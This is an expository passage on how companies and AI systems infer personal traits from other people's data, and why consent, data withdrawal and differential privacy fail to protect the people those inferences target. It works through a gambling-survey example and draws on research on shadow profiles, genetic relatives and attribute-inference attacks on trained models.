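The remaining way to improve is to learn from more data about other people. *PersonaFingerprint* (Song, Wang and Martin, 2026) measured the effect of this using encrypted web traffic. A company that runs a VPN can't read its customers' encrypted traffic, but it can see the size and timing of each packet of data. The researchers had AI agents browse ten real websites while acting out 15 personas, such as a price-sensitive shopper and a cautious older user. They then trained a classifier to tell from 1,000 packets which persona was browsing, or whether it was someone else.

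| Training samples per persona | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 500 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 65% |
| 2,000 | 76% |
| 5,000 | 84% |

Random guessing would have scored about 6%, so this is a large and steady improvement. But it is little evidence about population-level inference, because the extra samples all came from the same 15 personas. The classifier was getting better at recognising personas it had already seen, whereas the woman in the survey example is new to the model. When the traffic came from a persona outside the 15, the classifier wrongly assigned it to one of them 34% of the time. The personas were also AI agents following a script about how such people browse, so real shoppers and real older users may be harder to tell apart.

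With real strangers, adding more contributors can stop helping. In the gambling survey of 10,000 contributors, the estimate is 30%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 33%. With a million contributors, that range would narrow to between 29.3% and 30.0%. The advertiser would then know the rate in the group almost exactly, but would be no surer about the woman.

A bigger survey helps more if the advertiser can see many cues, because it includes enough people with rare combinations of cues to learn from. A combination found in one person in 10,000 will turn up about once in the original survey and about 100 times in a survey of a million people.

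There is evidence that this benefit also fades. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026) retrained its models on increasingly large samples, up to 3 million people for the register data. The gains for the survey models shrank after about 1,000 people. The study concludes that a larger sample alone is unlikely to improve predictions much with either kind of data.

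### Has anyone fitted a scaling law?

AI developers use scaling laws, formulas fitted to the results of many training runs, to forecast how much a model will improve with more parameters, data or computing power. Nobody appears to have fitted one for trait inference. Song and colleagues have four points on a curve for 15 artificial personas. Lermen and colleagues fitted a line to recall against the number of candidates, rather than against model capability. At a precision of 90%, recall falls from 68% among 1,000 people to 55% among 89,000.

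A proper test would need writing by many people whose traits the researchers know, and a series of models that differ only in size. Without such a test, claims about how fast this ability is growing rest on comparisons between a few models at a time. The ability has mostly improved since 2023, but nobody can say how much better the next generation of models will be.

### Why the cues set a limit

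Suppose two women show the same browsing pattern, and the advertiser can see nothing else about them. Only one has a gambling problem. Any model will give them the same probability of having a gambling problem because it receives the same input for both, so it can't be certain and correct about both.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, explain this with a standard result in statistics. Call the cues X, the truth Y (1 if the person has the trait and 0 if not) and the model's guess f(X). The average squared error then splits into two parts:

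E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

Prediction error has two parts. The irreducible error measures how much people with identical cues differ from one another, and the learning error measures how far the model's guess is from the true average for people with those cues. More contributors or a better model can reduce only the learning error. Reducing the irreducible error requires different or more detailed information about the target.

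In the survey example, the best possible prediction is 29.6% for everyone who shows the pattern and 3.2% for everyone who doesn't. A model that made exactly these predictions would have no learning error, but its average squared error would be 0.0431, only slightly better than the 0.0475 from predicting 5% for everybody. Researchers often report this kind of improvement as R², which is 0 for a model that always predicts the average and 1 for a perfect model. Here the highest possible R² is about 0.09.

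A better cue would raise the limit. With a base rate of 5%, a cue with likelihood ratio L gives a probability of L / (L + 19):

| Likelihood ratio | Chance of a gambling problem |
|---|---|
| 8 | 30% |
| 20 | 51% |
| 50 | 72% |
| 171 | 90% |
| 361 | 95% |
| 1,881 | 99% |

A ratio of 361 is very high for a single cue. To reach it, a cue shown by 40% of people with a gambling problem could appear in only about 10 of the other 9,500 people, whereas the browsing pattern appears in 475 of them.

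Several weaker cues can combine into strong evidence. Three independent patterns with a ratio of 8 each multiply to 512, which gives a probability of 96%. But if each pattern appears in 40% of people with a gambling problem, only 6.4% of them show all three. In the survey, that is 32 of the 500 people with a problem, plus about one person without one. The advertiser could be nearly certain about those 32 people but much less sure about the other 468. This is why a system can guess very accurately about some people and still be mediocre on average.

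When a system reads months of someone's messages, researchers can't calculate the limit by comparing people with identical data, because no two people write exactly the same messages. They can only measure how well the best model does and check whether more capable models do better. Even if scores level off, the models may not have reached the limit. The three systems in Behnam and colleagues' test got almost the same score, but they also added the same sort of unsupported detail, which suggests a shared mistake more than a shared limit.

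### How predictable are people's lives?

In 2017, the organisers of the Fragile Families Challenge invited researchers to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds in American cities, including their school grades and whether their household had suffered material hardship. The researchers had nearly 13,000 variables about each child's life up to the age of nine, from a study that interviewed more than 4,200 families over 15 years. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that all 160 submitted models performed poorly. According to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), the best ones reached an R² of about 0.2 on several outcomes. The best R² for grades was 0.19, only about twice what a single browsing pattern can achieve in the survey example.

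Lundberg and colleagues then interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. They chose many whose children's grades had been far higher or lower than the best model predicted. Charles, for example, attended an online school and usually did well. For one term he worked in the basement, where he often played video games, and his average fell to 1.75, when the model had predicted 3.15. His mother then banned him from the basement and his grades recovered. A survey that ended when he was nine could not have captured this. The interviews also revealed things the survey could have asked about but didn't, but they did not identify a small set of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

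In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) checked whether the six outcomes had been unlucky choices. They used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15 and trained up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average for everyone.

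A few outcomes were much more predictable:

- whether the child's main caregiver was married to the other biological parent (0.63)
- the child's height (0.62)
- household income (0.53)

Complicated methods added little, with a median gain of 0.01 over a formula with only one variable. Even for height, where the gain was unusually large, a formula using only the child's sex and height at age nine did about as well as the best model.

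These results don't transfer directly to AI systems that guess traits. Cantrell and colleagues used conventional machine learning on about 2,100 families, and they acknowledge that newer methods might do better. Their task was also harder in one important respect, because it involved predicting events six years ahead. Guessing whether someone has a gambling problem today doesn't require predicting later events. This difference may partly explain why Facebook Likes could distinguish Democrats from Republicans so well, while thousands of survey answers could hardly predict a teenager's grades.

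But missing and imprecise information limits guesses about the present too, and one good question can be more useful than a huge dataset. Cantrell and colleagues cite research in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than large official registers did, largely because it asked people whether they intended to have children. Someone who wants to know what a person intends may have to get them to talk about it, and people do talk about their intentions with chatbots.

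### Personality

Advertisers and campaigners often care less about someone's age or income than about how they will react, and more detail about a person can make a model worse at predicting that. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) asked models to respond as people with given characteristics, starting with just an age and a gender, then adding education, decision style and background. The simulated people became more alike as the descriptions became more detailed. In one model, the average distance between its internal representations of them fell by nearly 60%.

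The simulations also became less accurate. In tests of marketing and user behaviour, models given only an age and a gender predicted responses with 61.8% accuracy, compared with 52.7% for models given detailed AI-generated customer profiles and 50.7% for those given expert-defined profiles. The models also failed to reproduce real disagreements between groups. When GPT-4o simulated which websites different groups like, pairs of groups that disagreed more in reality tended to disagree less in the simulation.

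This study tested simulation rather than inference, and it used older models. Its results also show that the models failed to use available information, a learning error that better models could reduce. But even a model that inferred someone's demographics perfectly would be limited by how much demographics can predict. Behnam and colleagues cite a measurement in which demographics explained only 1.5% of the variance in how people respond.

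## Why does refusing consent not protect a person?

A woman who doesn't want an AI system to guess her traits can keep her record out of the data the model learns from, or withhold the cues it needs to make the guess. Keeping her record out barely changes what the model can infer about her. Withholding cues can work, but most people are bad at it, and its success depends partly on what other people do.

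### Refusing to contribute

In the survey example, 200 contributors have a gambling problem and show the browsing pattern. Suppose one of them withdraws from the survey. Of the 674 remaining people who show the pattern, 199 have a gambling problem, so the advertiser's estimate falls from 29.6% to 29.5%. If she later becomes a target, the advertiser will treat her just as it would have if she had stayed.

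Mass refusal doesn't help much more if it is random. If 90% of the 10,000 people refuse, about 68 of the remaining 1,000 will show the pattern and about 20 of those will have a gambling problem, which is still about 30%. The estimate's standard error, which measures how far it typically falls from the true figure, rises from about 2 percentage points to about 6. But a company can make up for this by asking more people. If it asked a million and 99% refused at random, it would still have 10,000 contributors.

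The few people who disclose a trait determine what companies can infer about everyone else, which Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) call the "tyranny of the minority" in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*. In their example, an American retail chain studied the purchases of the few customers who had used its baby shower registry, then looked for similar purchases among the rest to predict who was pregnant. Staying off the registry therefore did little to keep a customer's pregnancy private.

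Refusing consent protects a person less as the people who do consent become a more representative sample. But people who refuse often differ from people who agree, so that sample may not be representative.

### When the people who refuse are different

People with a gambling problem have more reason than others to avoid a survey about gambling. Suppose 60% of them refuse, along with 20% of everyone else. The survey would then include 80 people who have both the problem and the pattern, and 380 who have only the pattern. The advertiser's estimate would drop from 30% to 17%.

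However, an advertiser that knows the true base rate from another source, such as a national health survey, can correct the estimate. The pattern still appears in 40% of contributors with a gambling problem and 5% of those without one, so the likelihood ratio is still 8. Applying it to the true base rate of 5% brings the estimate back to 29.6%.

Refusing can even backfire, because refusal can itself be evidence of a gambling problem. The advertiser can work out that 300 of the 2,200 people who refused have one. If refusal has nothing to do with browsing, 215 of the 2,200 show the pattern, and 120 of those 215 have a gambling problem. A target who shows the pattern and is known to have refused therefore has a 56% chance of having the problem, compared with 30% for someone who shows the pattern but was never approached by the survey.

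Refusals would do lasting damage to the model only if they depended on the trait and the cue together. If 150 of the 200 people with both refused and everyone else took part, the likelihood ratio would fall to just under 3, and even an advertiser that knew the base rate would estimate only a 13% chance that someone with the cue has the trait. But those 150 people would have to know which browsing pattern reveals the trait, and companies usually discover such patterns only after collecting the data.

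### Predictive privacy

Since contributors' consent can't protect the target, Mühlhoff defines predictive privacy by whether the target knew about the prediction and accepted it, and whether it could lead to unequal treatment. This definition applies whether or not the contributors consented.

Mühlhoff's proposal goes further than some similar ones. Loi and Christen's "inferential privacy" covers only logically valid inferences, so it leaves out a guess about one woman based on her group's 30% figure. Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a "right to reasonable inferences", which might allow an advertiser to act on that guess if its statistics were sound, but Mühlhoff would still object.

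The definition of predictive privacy seems too broad, even if a statistical guess can violate privacy. A cashier who asks only young-looking customers for proof of age is predicting personal information and treating people unequally because of it, often against their will. A rule based on predictive privacy would need a further test to distinguish this from a lender secretly guessing whether someone gambles.

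### Why people sell their data cheaply

Economists call the minority's effect on everyone else an externality, a cost that a deal imposes on someone who isn't part of it. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows how this can push the price of data far below the value people put on their privacy.

Their simplest case has two people, here called Ana and Ben, and a company that wants to predict a trait of each. Each person's data are a noisy measure of that person's trait, and on their own they remove half of the company's uncertainty about it. If the correlation between the two traits is ρ, Ben's data also remove ρ²/2 of the uncertainty about Ana. The lowest price that Ana will accept once Ben has sold is

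price = v(2 − ρ²)² / (2(4 − ρ²))

where v is what it would cost her if the company removed all its uncertainty about her.

Suppose that ρ is 0.9 and v is $120 for both of them, while complete information about either would be worth $100 to the company. Their privacy is worth more than the information, so the best outcome overall is that neither sells. These are the results:

| | Only Ana sells | Both sell |
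|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty removed about Ana | 50% | 63% |
| Uncertainty removed about Ben | 41% | 63% |
| Ana's loss of privacy | $60 | $75 |
| Ben's loss of privacy | $49 | $75 |
| Lowest price Ana accepts | $60 | $27 |
| Total paid by the company | $60 | $53 |

If Ben keeps his data, Ana won't sell hers for less than $60. But if he sells, the company learns a lot about her even if she keeps hers. Her own data then remove only another 22% of the uncertainty about her, so she will sell for $27, and so will Ben. The company pays less for both people's data than it would for Ana's alone. Even after being paid, Ana and Ben lose a total of $97, while the company gains only $72.

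The result depends on how alike Ana and Ben are. With a correlation of 0.5, the company would have to pay each of them $49. It also depends on what they expect of each other, because at $27 Ana would refuse if she thought Ben would too. The model assumes that when both outcomes are possible, the company gets the one it prefers. Competition between companies doesn't solve the problem, and Acemoglu and colleagues find that it can make things worse.

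*The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) models a company that buys data from consumers and sells it to a producer, who uses it to set prices. The company has to compensate each consumer only for the harm her own disclosure does to her, and that harm shrinks as more people contribute. If the consumers are similar to one another, the company prefers to collect their data anonymously, because it can profit from what the data shows about the market without knowing who anyone is.

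The externality can also be positive. One driver's location data help other drivers avoid traffic, and Bergemann and colleagues point out that consumers can learn about their own preferences from other people's data. So the models don't show that all data sharing is harmful, and they don't measure the size of the harm in real markets. But they undercut a common argument that people who give away their data for a free app can't care much about privacy. A person can rationally accept a low price for their data when most of what it would show can already be inferred from other people's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point.

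### People who never joined

People who never signed up for a service are the clearest test of whether refusing works. A "shadow profile" is a set of facts about someone that a social network could assemble from what other people share. *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer, 2014) distinguishes partial shadow profiles, which fill in what users left out, from full ones, which describe people with no account. Full profiles are possible because users upload their phone and email contacts. In 2013, a bug revealed that Facebook had been storing contact details gathered from other users' address books.

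Sarigol and colleagues used 3.4 million public profiles from Friendster, a network that preceded Facebook. To simulate partial profiles, they hid some users' sexual orientation and predicted it, partly from the profiles of their friends and their friends' friends. The model found only 2% to 4% of lesbian users, but up to 60% of its guesses that a user was lesbian were right, so a few people lost their privacy partly because of who their friends were.

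Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, studied whether data from a social network's users can predict the traits of people without accounts. Researchers can't easily check guesses about people who never join, so he used records of Friendster's growth and treated everyone who hadn't yet joined as an outsider. Data from existing users predicted outsiders' sexual orientation and relationship status. The predictions improved as the network grew and as more users shared their contacts, and each effect strengthened the other. Garcia notes that this doesn't show that platforms build profiles of outsiders, according to Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*.

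In *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018) guessed where people who had not yet joined Twitter lived. They picked the most common city among each person's friends who were already on Twitter and had used its phone app. The researchers took this app use to mean that the friends had shared their contacts. The guesses were correct 32% of the time, and their median error was 69 kilometres, compared with 6,309 kilometres for guesses based on random users. The error was smaller for people with more such friends.

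Both of Garcia's studies are limited because all of the "outsiders" eventually joined. People who stay away for good may have fewer friends on the network, or different ones. In the Twitter study, the researchers also identified people's friends from tweets those people sent after joining, assuming that the friends' contact lists would have revealed the same links earlier.

After someone deletes their account, a platform could keep 95% of its potential accuracy in predicting what they would post, according to Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017) in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*. They collected 30.9 million posts by 927 Twitter users and the 15 accounts that each user mentioned most, then estimated how often an ideal algorithm could predict the next word a user would post. The limit was about 61% using only posts from those 15 accounts, and adding the user's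 own posts raised it to just 64%.

The 95% figure makes friends look more revealing than they are, because much of what people write is predictable whoever writes it. The limit using posts by unrelated users was already 51%, so by the same arithmetic strangers would provide 80% of the accuracy. Friends' posts account for about three-quarters of the remaining improvement above 51%, which is a more informative comparison. That is still a lot, but it shows how well a person's words can be predicted, not whether their illness or religion can be inferred.

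People who take a DNA test also reveal information about their relatives' DNA, including relatives they have never met. *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches* (Erlich, Shor and colleagues, 2018) studied the genetic data of 1.28 million people who had taken consumer tests and projected that about 60% of searches for people of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative. An investigator can often use that match, along with family trees and a few basic details, to identify the person. According to *Assessing Privacy Vulnerabilities in Genetic Data Sets*, a database needs to cover only 2% of a population to contain a third-cousin match for nearly anyone in that population, so the other 98% could refuse to take a test and nearly all of them would still be findable.

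Besides helping to re-identify someone, relatives' DNA can reveal what that person's own DNA contains. In *My sister's keeper?*, Cassa, Schmidt and colleagues (2008) inferred a person's genetic variants with 91.9% accuracy at places in the genome where their sibling had two copies of the more common variant. Much of that accuracy came from base rates. The rarer variant made up at most 20% of copies in the population, so at least 64% of people would be expected to have two common copies anyway.

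### Can people withhold the right cues?

A target who has no control over contributors, friends or cousins can still be careful about what she says, but to do that well she has to know which details reveal her traits. Wang and Feamster tested whether people know this by showing each of their 240 participants four short comments written by AI. Each comment allowed a model to infer one of eight traits, such as age, income or occupation, and participants rated how likely a model was to be able to infer each of the eight.

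Participants spotted the inferable trait 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). Only 8% of participants got all four right, while 14% missed all four. They also often expected a model to infer traits that it couldn't.

The researchers then told participants which trait the model had inferred and asked them to rewrite the comment to hide it. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. One commenter wrote about getting more respect from people for driving them around, which suggested a taxi driver. A participant changed this to giving people rides, but the model still guessed the job. ChatGPT, given the same task, removed any mention of driving. Its rewrites worked 50% of the time. Participants most often reworded the comments, which was the least effective strategy. Removing details or making them vaguer worked better.

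People might try harder to protect their own secrets than those of an invented writer. But the participants knew that the study was about inference and, when rewriting, knew exactly what to hide. Someone chatting with an AI system has neither advantage. If she can't tell what her words reveal, agreeing to share them isn't informed consent to everything a model can infer from them.

Hiding a cue may not protect people if only those with something to hide do it. Suppose everyone who shows the browsing pattern starts to block tracking, and nobody else does. The people who block tracking are then the same 675 who showed the pattern, and the advertiser's estimate for them is still 30%. The estimate returns to the base rate of 5% only if people without the pattern block tracking too. A browser that blocks tracking by default would achieve this, because blocking would no longer reveal anything about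 its users.

### Consent to the prediction itself

Another reply is that companies ask for consent at the wrong stage. Instead of asking people to share their browsing histories, an advertiser could ask, "May we estimate whether you have a gambling problem?" This fits Mühlhoff's definition, which depends on what the target knows and wants. The target also doesn't need to know which details are revealing, which Wang and Feamster's participants found hard to judge. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* likewise argues that a remedy has to address the inference, for example by forbidding companies to use data to make it.

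For refusal to protect people, a company would have to do two things that ordinary consent forms don't require. It would have to ask everyone for consent, because asking only those who show the pattern would mean it had already guessed the trait. It would also have to treat people who refuse as if it knew nothing about them, or their refusal would again become a clue to the trait.

The hardest part of requiring consent for predictions is deciding what counts as one. An advertiser could train a model to predict who will click on a casino's late-night offers, and the model might pick out many people with gambling problems without estimating whether anyone has one. A rule that covers only named traits would miss this, while one that covers every prediction would apply to most of what online services do, and people would probably click through the consent requests without reading them. Under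 either rule, an outside inspector would need access to the company's models, because people can't see what has been predicted about them unless someone tells them.

### Deciding together

If one person's disclosure affects everyone else, people could decide as a group whether to disclose. Ana and Ben, for example, would do better by bargaining together. They would ask for at least $75 each to cover everything they stood to lose, and the company would refuse because the information is worth only $63 per person to it. Neither would sell, which is the best outcome.

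Garcia, in *Complex Privacy in Online Social Networks*, suggests international data cooperatives, through which people could manage their data jointly. But a cooperative controls only its members' data, and the survey and DNA examples show how few outsiders' data a company needs to infer members' traits. To prevent this, the cooperative would need some power over outsiders, who may be happy to share their data. Mühlhoff accepts a version of this, drawing on philosophers who hold that people should not be entirely free to decide what they disclose to data companies. He also wants affected groups to be able to exercise rights such as access and deletion collectively. Someone would first have to identify those groups, because people who share a browsing pattern don't know that they have anything in common.

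Acemoglu and colleagues propose a mediator who would alter each person's data before passing them on, removing whatever is correlated with other people's data. People could then sell information about themselves without exposing anyone else. But the mediator would have to know how everyone's data are related, so people would have to trust it a great deal. The altered data would also be much less useful for medical research, which uses participants' data to learn about patients in general.

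Barocas and Nissenbaum point to medicine, where consent is not the only safeguard. Before patients are asked to join a clinical trial, an ethics board has already judged that its likely benefits justify its risks. A similar board for predictions could rule out some uses before a company asked anyone for consent. It would need the authority to inspect commercial models and stop their use. It would also have to judge purposes as well as data, because a clinic could use a browsing pattern to offer treatment while a casino used the same pattern to find customers.

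## Why does differential privacy not prevent these inferences?

Differential privacy protects the records of people who took part in the survey. The woman in the example didn't take part, so a company can fully keep its privacy promise to contributors and still estimate that she has a 30% chance of having a gambling problem.

### What the definition promises

Differential privacy is a property of the procedure that turns a dataset into a published result, such as a table or a trained model. The procedure must involve some randomness. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, give the standard definition. A procedure K has ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ by one person's record, and for any set S of possible results,

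Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

A differentially private procedure must be almost as likely to publish any given result without any one person's record as with it. The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) sets how close the two probabilities must be. When ε is 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so no result can be more than about 1.65 times as likely with a person's record as without it. When ε is 0, the results are perfectly private but useless, because they don't depend on the data at all.

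Suppose a survey contributor has a gambling problem and shows the browsing pattern. The survey table counts 200 people with both if it includes her record and 199 if it doesn't. The organisers add random noise to the count and publish 203. If ε is 0.5, they are at most 1.65 times as likely to publish that number if she took part as if she didn't. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that she took part could therefore raise that estimate to at most 62%.

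Differential privacy compares two possible worlds, one with a person's record in the data and one without it. In both, the organisers publish a table and an advertiser reads it, and the definition doesn't limit how much the advertiser learns from it. If a woman never took part, she has no record to remove, so the two worlds are identical and the guarantee holds for her whatever the advertiser infers.

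### Adding noise to the survey

The usual way to make a table of counts differentially private is to add noise to each count from a Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero. The scale of the noise is the largest change one person can make to the counts, divided by ε. Each contributor to the survey is in exactly one of the four cells, so adding or removing a person changes one count by 1. With ε at 0.5, the scale is 2, and the noise on each count has a standard deviation of about 2.8.

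The organisers might therefore publish 203 instead of 200 for people with the problem and the pattern, and 473 instead of 475 for people with only the pattern. The advertiser's estimate would then be 203 out of 676, or 30.0%, when the exact counts give 29.6%. In general, if the true counts are a and b and the noise on each has standard deviation σ, the typical shift in the estimate is about

σ√(a² + b²) / (a + b)²

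which comes to 0.3 percentage points here. The survey's ordinary sampling error is 1.8 points, about six times as large.

| ε | Standard deviation of the noise on each count | Typical shift with 10,000 contributors | Typical shift with 1 million contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.3 points | 0.003 points |
| 0.1 | 14 | 1.6 points | 0.016 points |
| 0.01 | 141 | roughly 16 points | 0.16 points |

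Very strong noise would protect the woman, because an estimate that is typically off by 16 points is little use to an advertiser, but that estimate would be just as little use to a health service planning treatment for gamblers. A larger survey also removes this protection, because the noise stays the same size while the counts grow. With a million contributors, even an ε of 0.01 adds less error than sampling does (0.18 points), and each contributor still has the full differential privacy guarantee.

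### Why no useful release can promise more

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius set a more ambitious goal. Nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a statistical database that they couldn't have learned without it. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) writes this as

Pr[P(i) | M(D)] ≈ Pr[P(i)]

where P(i) is any statement about person i and M(D) is what the organisers publish. This goal does compare an observer's knowledge before and after the release, and the gambling survey fails to meet it. An advertiser who saw the woman's browsing but didn't know what it meant would have put her chance of a gambling problem at 5%, and the survey raises that to 30%. Dalenius called this inferential disclosure. In the review's example, statistics show that 99 of the 100 people in Alice's zip code smoke, so a reader can guess that Alice does.

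Dwork and Naor proved that no useful release can meet Dalenius's goal in general. They introduce the proof with an example in which the exact height of Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is a secret. An observer knows that she is "two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman", so he can work out her height once someone publishes the average heights of women by nationality. Adding noise to the published figures doesn't prevent this unless the noise is strong enough to hide the average itself. The inference works even if Gross is not in the database, which Dwork and Naor call surprising.

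The full proof replaces the remark about Lithuanians with a coded hint, which can be built for any useful release and any secret:

1. Write down, as a string of bits, some facts that readers will learn from the release and could not have guessed beforehand. A release that taught nobody anything would have no such facts, but it would also be useless.
2. Use a standard tool called a randomness extractor to turn those facts into a shorter string, r, that looks like a series of coin tosses.
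3. Write the secret about the person as a string of the same length, y.
4. Combine the two strings bit by bit, writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. Give the observer the result as a hint, along with the settings of the extractor.

If the secret is 1011 and r is 0110, the hint is 1101. Someone with only the hint learns nothing about the secret, because r could be any four-bit string and so could the secret. Someone who also reads the release can work out r and combine it with the hint to recover 1011. Cryptographers call a string used like r a one-time pad.

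Noise makes this harder, because whoever prepares the hint can't know which noisy version of the facts the observer will see. Dwork and Naor solve this with a "fuzzy" extractor, which uses error correction to produce the same r from any version close enough to the truth. If the facts are hard enough to guess in advance, an observer who has the hint almost always recovers the secret with the release and almost never without it.

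Dwork and Naor admit that their observer is "arguably contrived", since people rarely have encrypted hints about each other. But their proof does show that no useful release can be safe against every observer. An encrypted message is safe because only its recipient has the key. A statistical release can't be protected this way, because the reader it is meant to inform may also be the person who misuses it.

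Dwork and McSherry's definition therefore gives only a weaker guarantee about one person's record. Dwork and Naor acknowledge that under it "a bad disclosure can still occur", but that person's own data will not be the cause, and she could not have prevented the disclosure by withholding them.

### Guessing traits from private counts

A more realistic observer would assume only that people resemble others of the same age, sex and education. Cormode (2018), in *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy*, tested how far this assumption gets an attacker who sees nothing but differentially private counts. One of his datasets came from a census-like survey and covered 30,718 adults. The attacker used noisy counts, such as the number of women in each occupation, to build a naive Bayes classifier. To guess a private trait of someone whose other traits are t₁ to tₘ, it picks the value s that maximises

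Pr[s] × Pr[t₁ | s] × Pr[t₂ | s] × … × Pr[tₘ | s]

This combines independent cues in the same way as the example of the British chatbot user. Each person now adds to m counts instead of one, so the noise has to be m times as large. With a handful of traits and an ε between 0.1 and 1, the noise still changes each count only by a one- or two-digit number, which makes little difference in data on 30,000 people.

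Cormode's classifier predicted occupations about as accurately for people left out of the data as for those included. Lowering ε reduced its accuracy only gradually, and it still had some success at ε = 0.01. It was much better at predicting some people's traits than others'. It was more than 80% confident about marital status for a quarter of the adults, but about occupation for only 1%. In a second dataset, on internet use, it was that confident about occupation for 17% of people and about income for 3%. In the best cases, 85% of these confident predictions were right.

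Cormode also attacked data anonymised by an older method, which divides people into groups and publishes each group's private values without showing which value belongs to whom. When the groups were large enough, a similar attack did worse against this data than against the differentially private counts. Calling data "differentially private" therefore doesn't tell us how well strangers can guess someone's traits. The older method has other weaknesses, so this result doesn't make it safer overall.

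Cormode argues that a guess like this is a disclosure even if the person never contributed data, because the attacker couldn't have made it without the release. He imagines a genetic study that took years and cost millions of dollars. No attacker would run such a study to learn about one person, but once its statistics are public, anyone can use them to build a classifier for free.

### What a trained model gives away

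Companies also release trained models, and researchers have designed many attacks that use a model to infer a private trait of someone in its training data. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) tested how much these attacks depend on the model rather than on imputation. Survey researchers have used imputation since the 1970s to fill in missing values from known correlations.

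Most of the attacks tested added little or nothing. On US census data, guessing the most common race every time was right for 78% of people, imputation for 82%, and the best attack for 83%. Three other attacks did worse than always guessing the most common race. An attacker who already knows the population well learns little from the model.

Most real attackers know less, so Jayaraman and Evans varied how much data the attacker had. They trained a small neural network on 50,000 Texas hospital records to predict which surgical procedure each patient had. The attacker tried to identify the Hispanic patients, who made up about 28% of the records. The table shows the attacker's precision, the share of its 100 most confident guesses that were right. The attackers with access to the model also used imputation.

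| Records the attacker already has | Imputation alone | With queries to the model | With access to the model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

With 5,000 records, access to the model made no real difference. With only 50, imputation did slightly worse than picking patients at random, but access to the model's internals raised the precision from 0.24 to 0.50. The attacker looked for neurons that tended to be more active for Hispanic patients, a method similar to using the probes described earlier to infer a user's age or gender. Querying the model helped less, and most of those gains were within the margin of error. A company that publishes a model's weights may therefore reveal more about the population than one that only answers queries, though we can't tell from an experiment on a small network how much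 more a language model would reveal.

Differential privacy didn't stop the attack. When Jayaraman and Evans retrained the network with an ε of 1, precision for the attacker with 50 records barely changed, at 0.52. But the added noise reduced the network's accuracy at its proper task from 46% to 30% on new patients.

Removing patients from the training data didn't reliably protect them either. The attack on the model's internals identified about 39 Hispanic patients whom imputation missed. The researchers deleted those patients' records and retrained the network without differential privacy. About 23 of them remained exposed, and about 11 other patients became exposed. The attack relied on what the network had learned about Hispanic patients in general.

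These results make it harder to decide how to measure risk. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who guesses that construction workers are male. If 98% of them are, the guess will nearly always be right, but it reveals nothing specific to anyone in the data. The paper therefore argues that assessors need a baseline for what an attacker could infer about people in general. Using this baseline leaves those general inferences out of the measured risk. *RAPID* (2026) instead measures how accurately an attacker could infer sensitive traits from released data, because differential privacy "does not directly limit the accuracy of such inferences".

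### When people's records are correlated

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect a release, but other people's records can reveal the same fact about that person. Suppose a town publishes the number of people at each address who have a contagious disease, with Laplace noise of scale 2. Ten people share one house, and the disease spreads so easily that the true count is either 10 or 0. An observer who guesses that all ten are infected when the published number is above 5, and that none are otherwise, will be right 96% of the time, even though the release satisfies differential privacy with an ε of 0.5.

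If one of the ten withdraws her record, the count becomes 9 or 0. With the threshold at 4.5, the observer will still be right about her 95% of the time. Differential privacy is still satisfied, because her own record made almost no difference.

Dwork and Naor allow for this by giving a bound for groups. If c people's records change together, the probability of a result can change by a factor of up to e^(εc), which for this household is e⁵, or about 148. They expect the protection to break down as groups grow, because the purpose of a statistical release is to describe large groups. In 2011 the computer scientists Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala argued more generally in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* that nobody can guarantee both privacy and useful results without assumptions about how the data arose.

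In *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, Ghosh and Kleinberg (2017) define a privacy parameter based on the largest factor by which a release can change an observer's belief about one person's data. They then work out how far it can exceed ε, the differential privacy parameter. The two are equal if everyone's data are independent. The new parameter stays fairly small if the correlations are weak, or if each person's data are strongly correlated with only a few other people's. Otherwise it can be much larger than ε.

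For yes-or-no traits that are never negatively correlated, such as infections within a community, Ghosh and Kleinberg found an exact formula for the worst case. The same formula describes how strongly a magnet responds to an outside field. Each atom in a magnet tends to line up with its neighbours, so a slightly stronger field can sometimes make a great many atoms line up at once. Similarly, raising ε just past a critical value can cause a sudden jump in what an observer learns about each person. An ordinary procedure, publishing a total with Laplace noise, is enough to produce the worst case.

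The records in the survey example are also correlated, though less obviously, because an advertiser who doesn't yet know how browsing relates to gambling learns something about everyone from each contributor. For a target who shows the pattern, the survey multiplies the advertiser's estimate of the odds of a gambling problem by 8, even though no single record could have changed the probability of any published result by a factor of more than 1.65.

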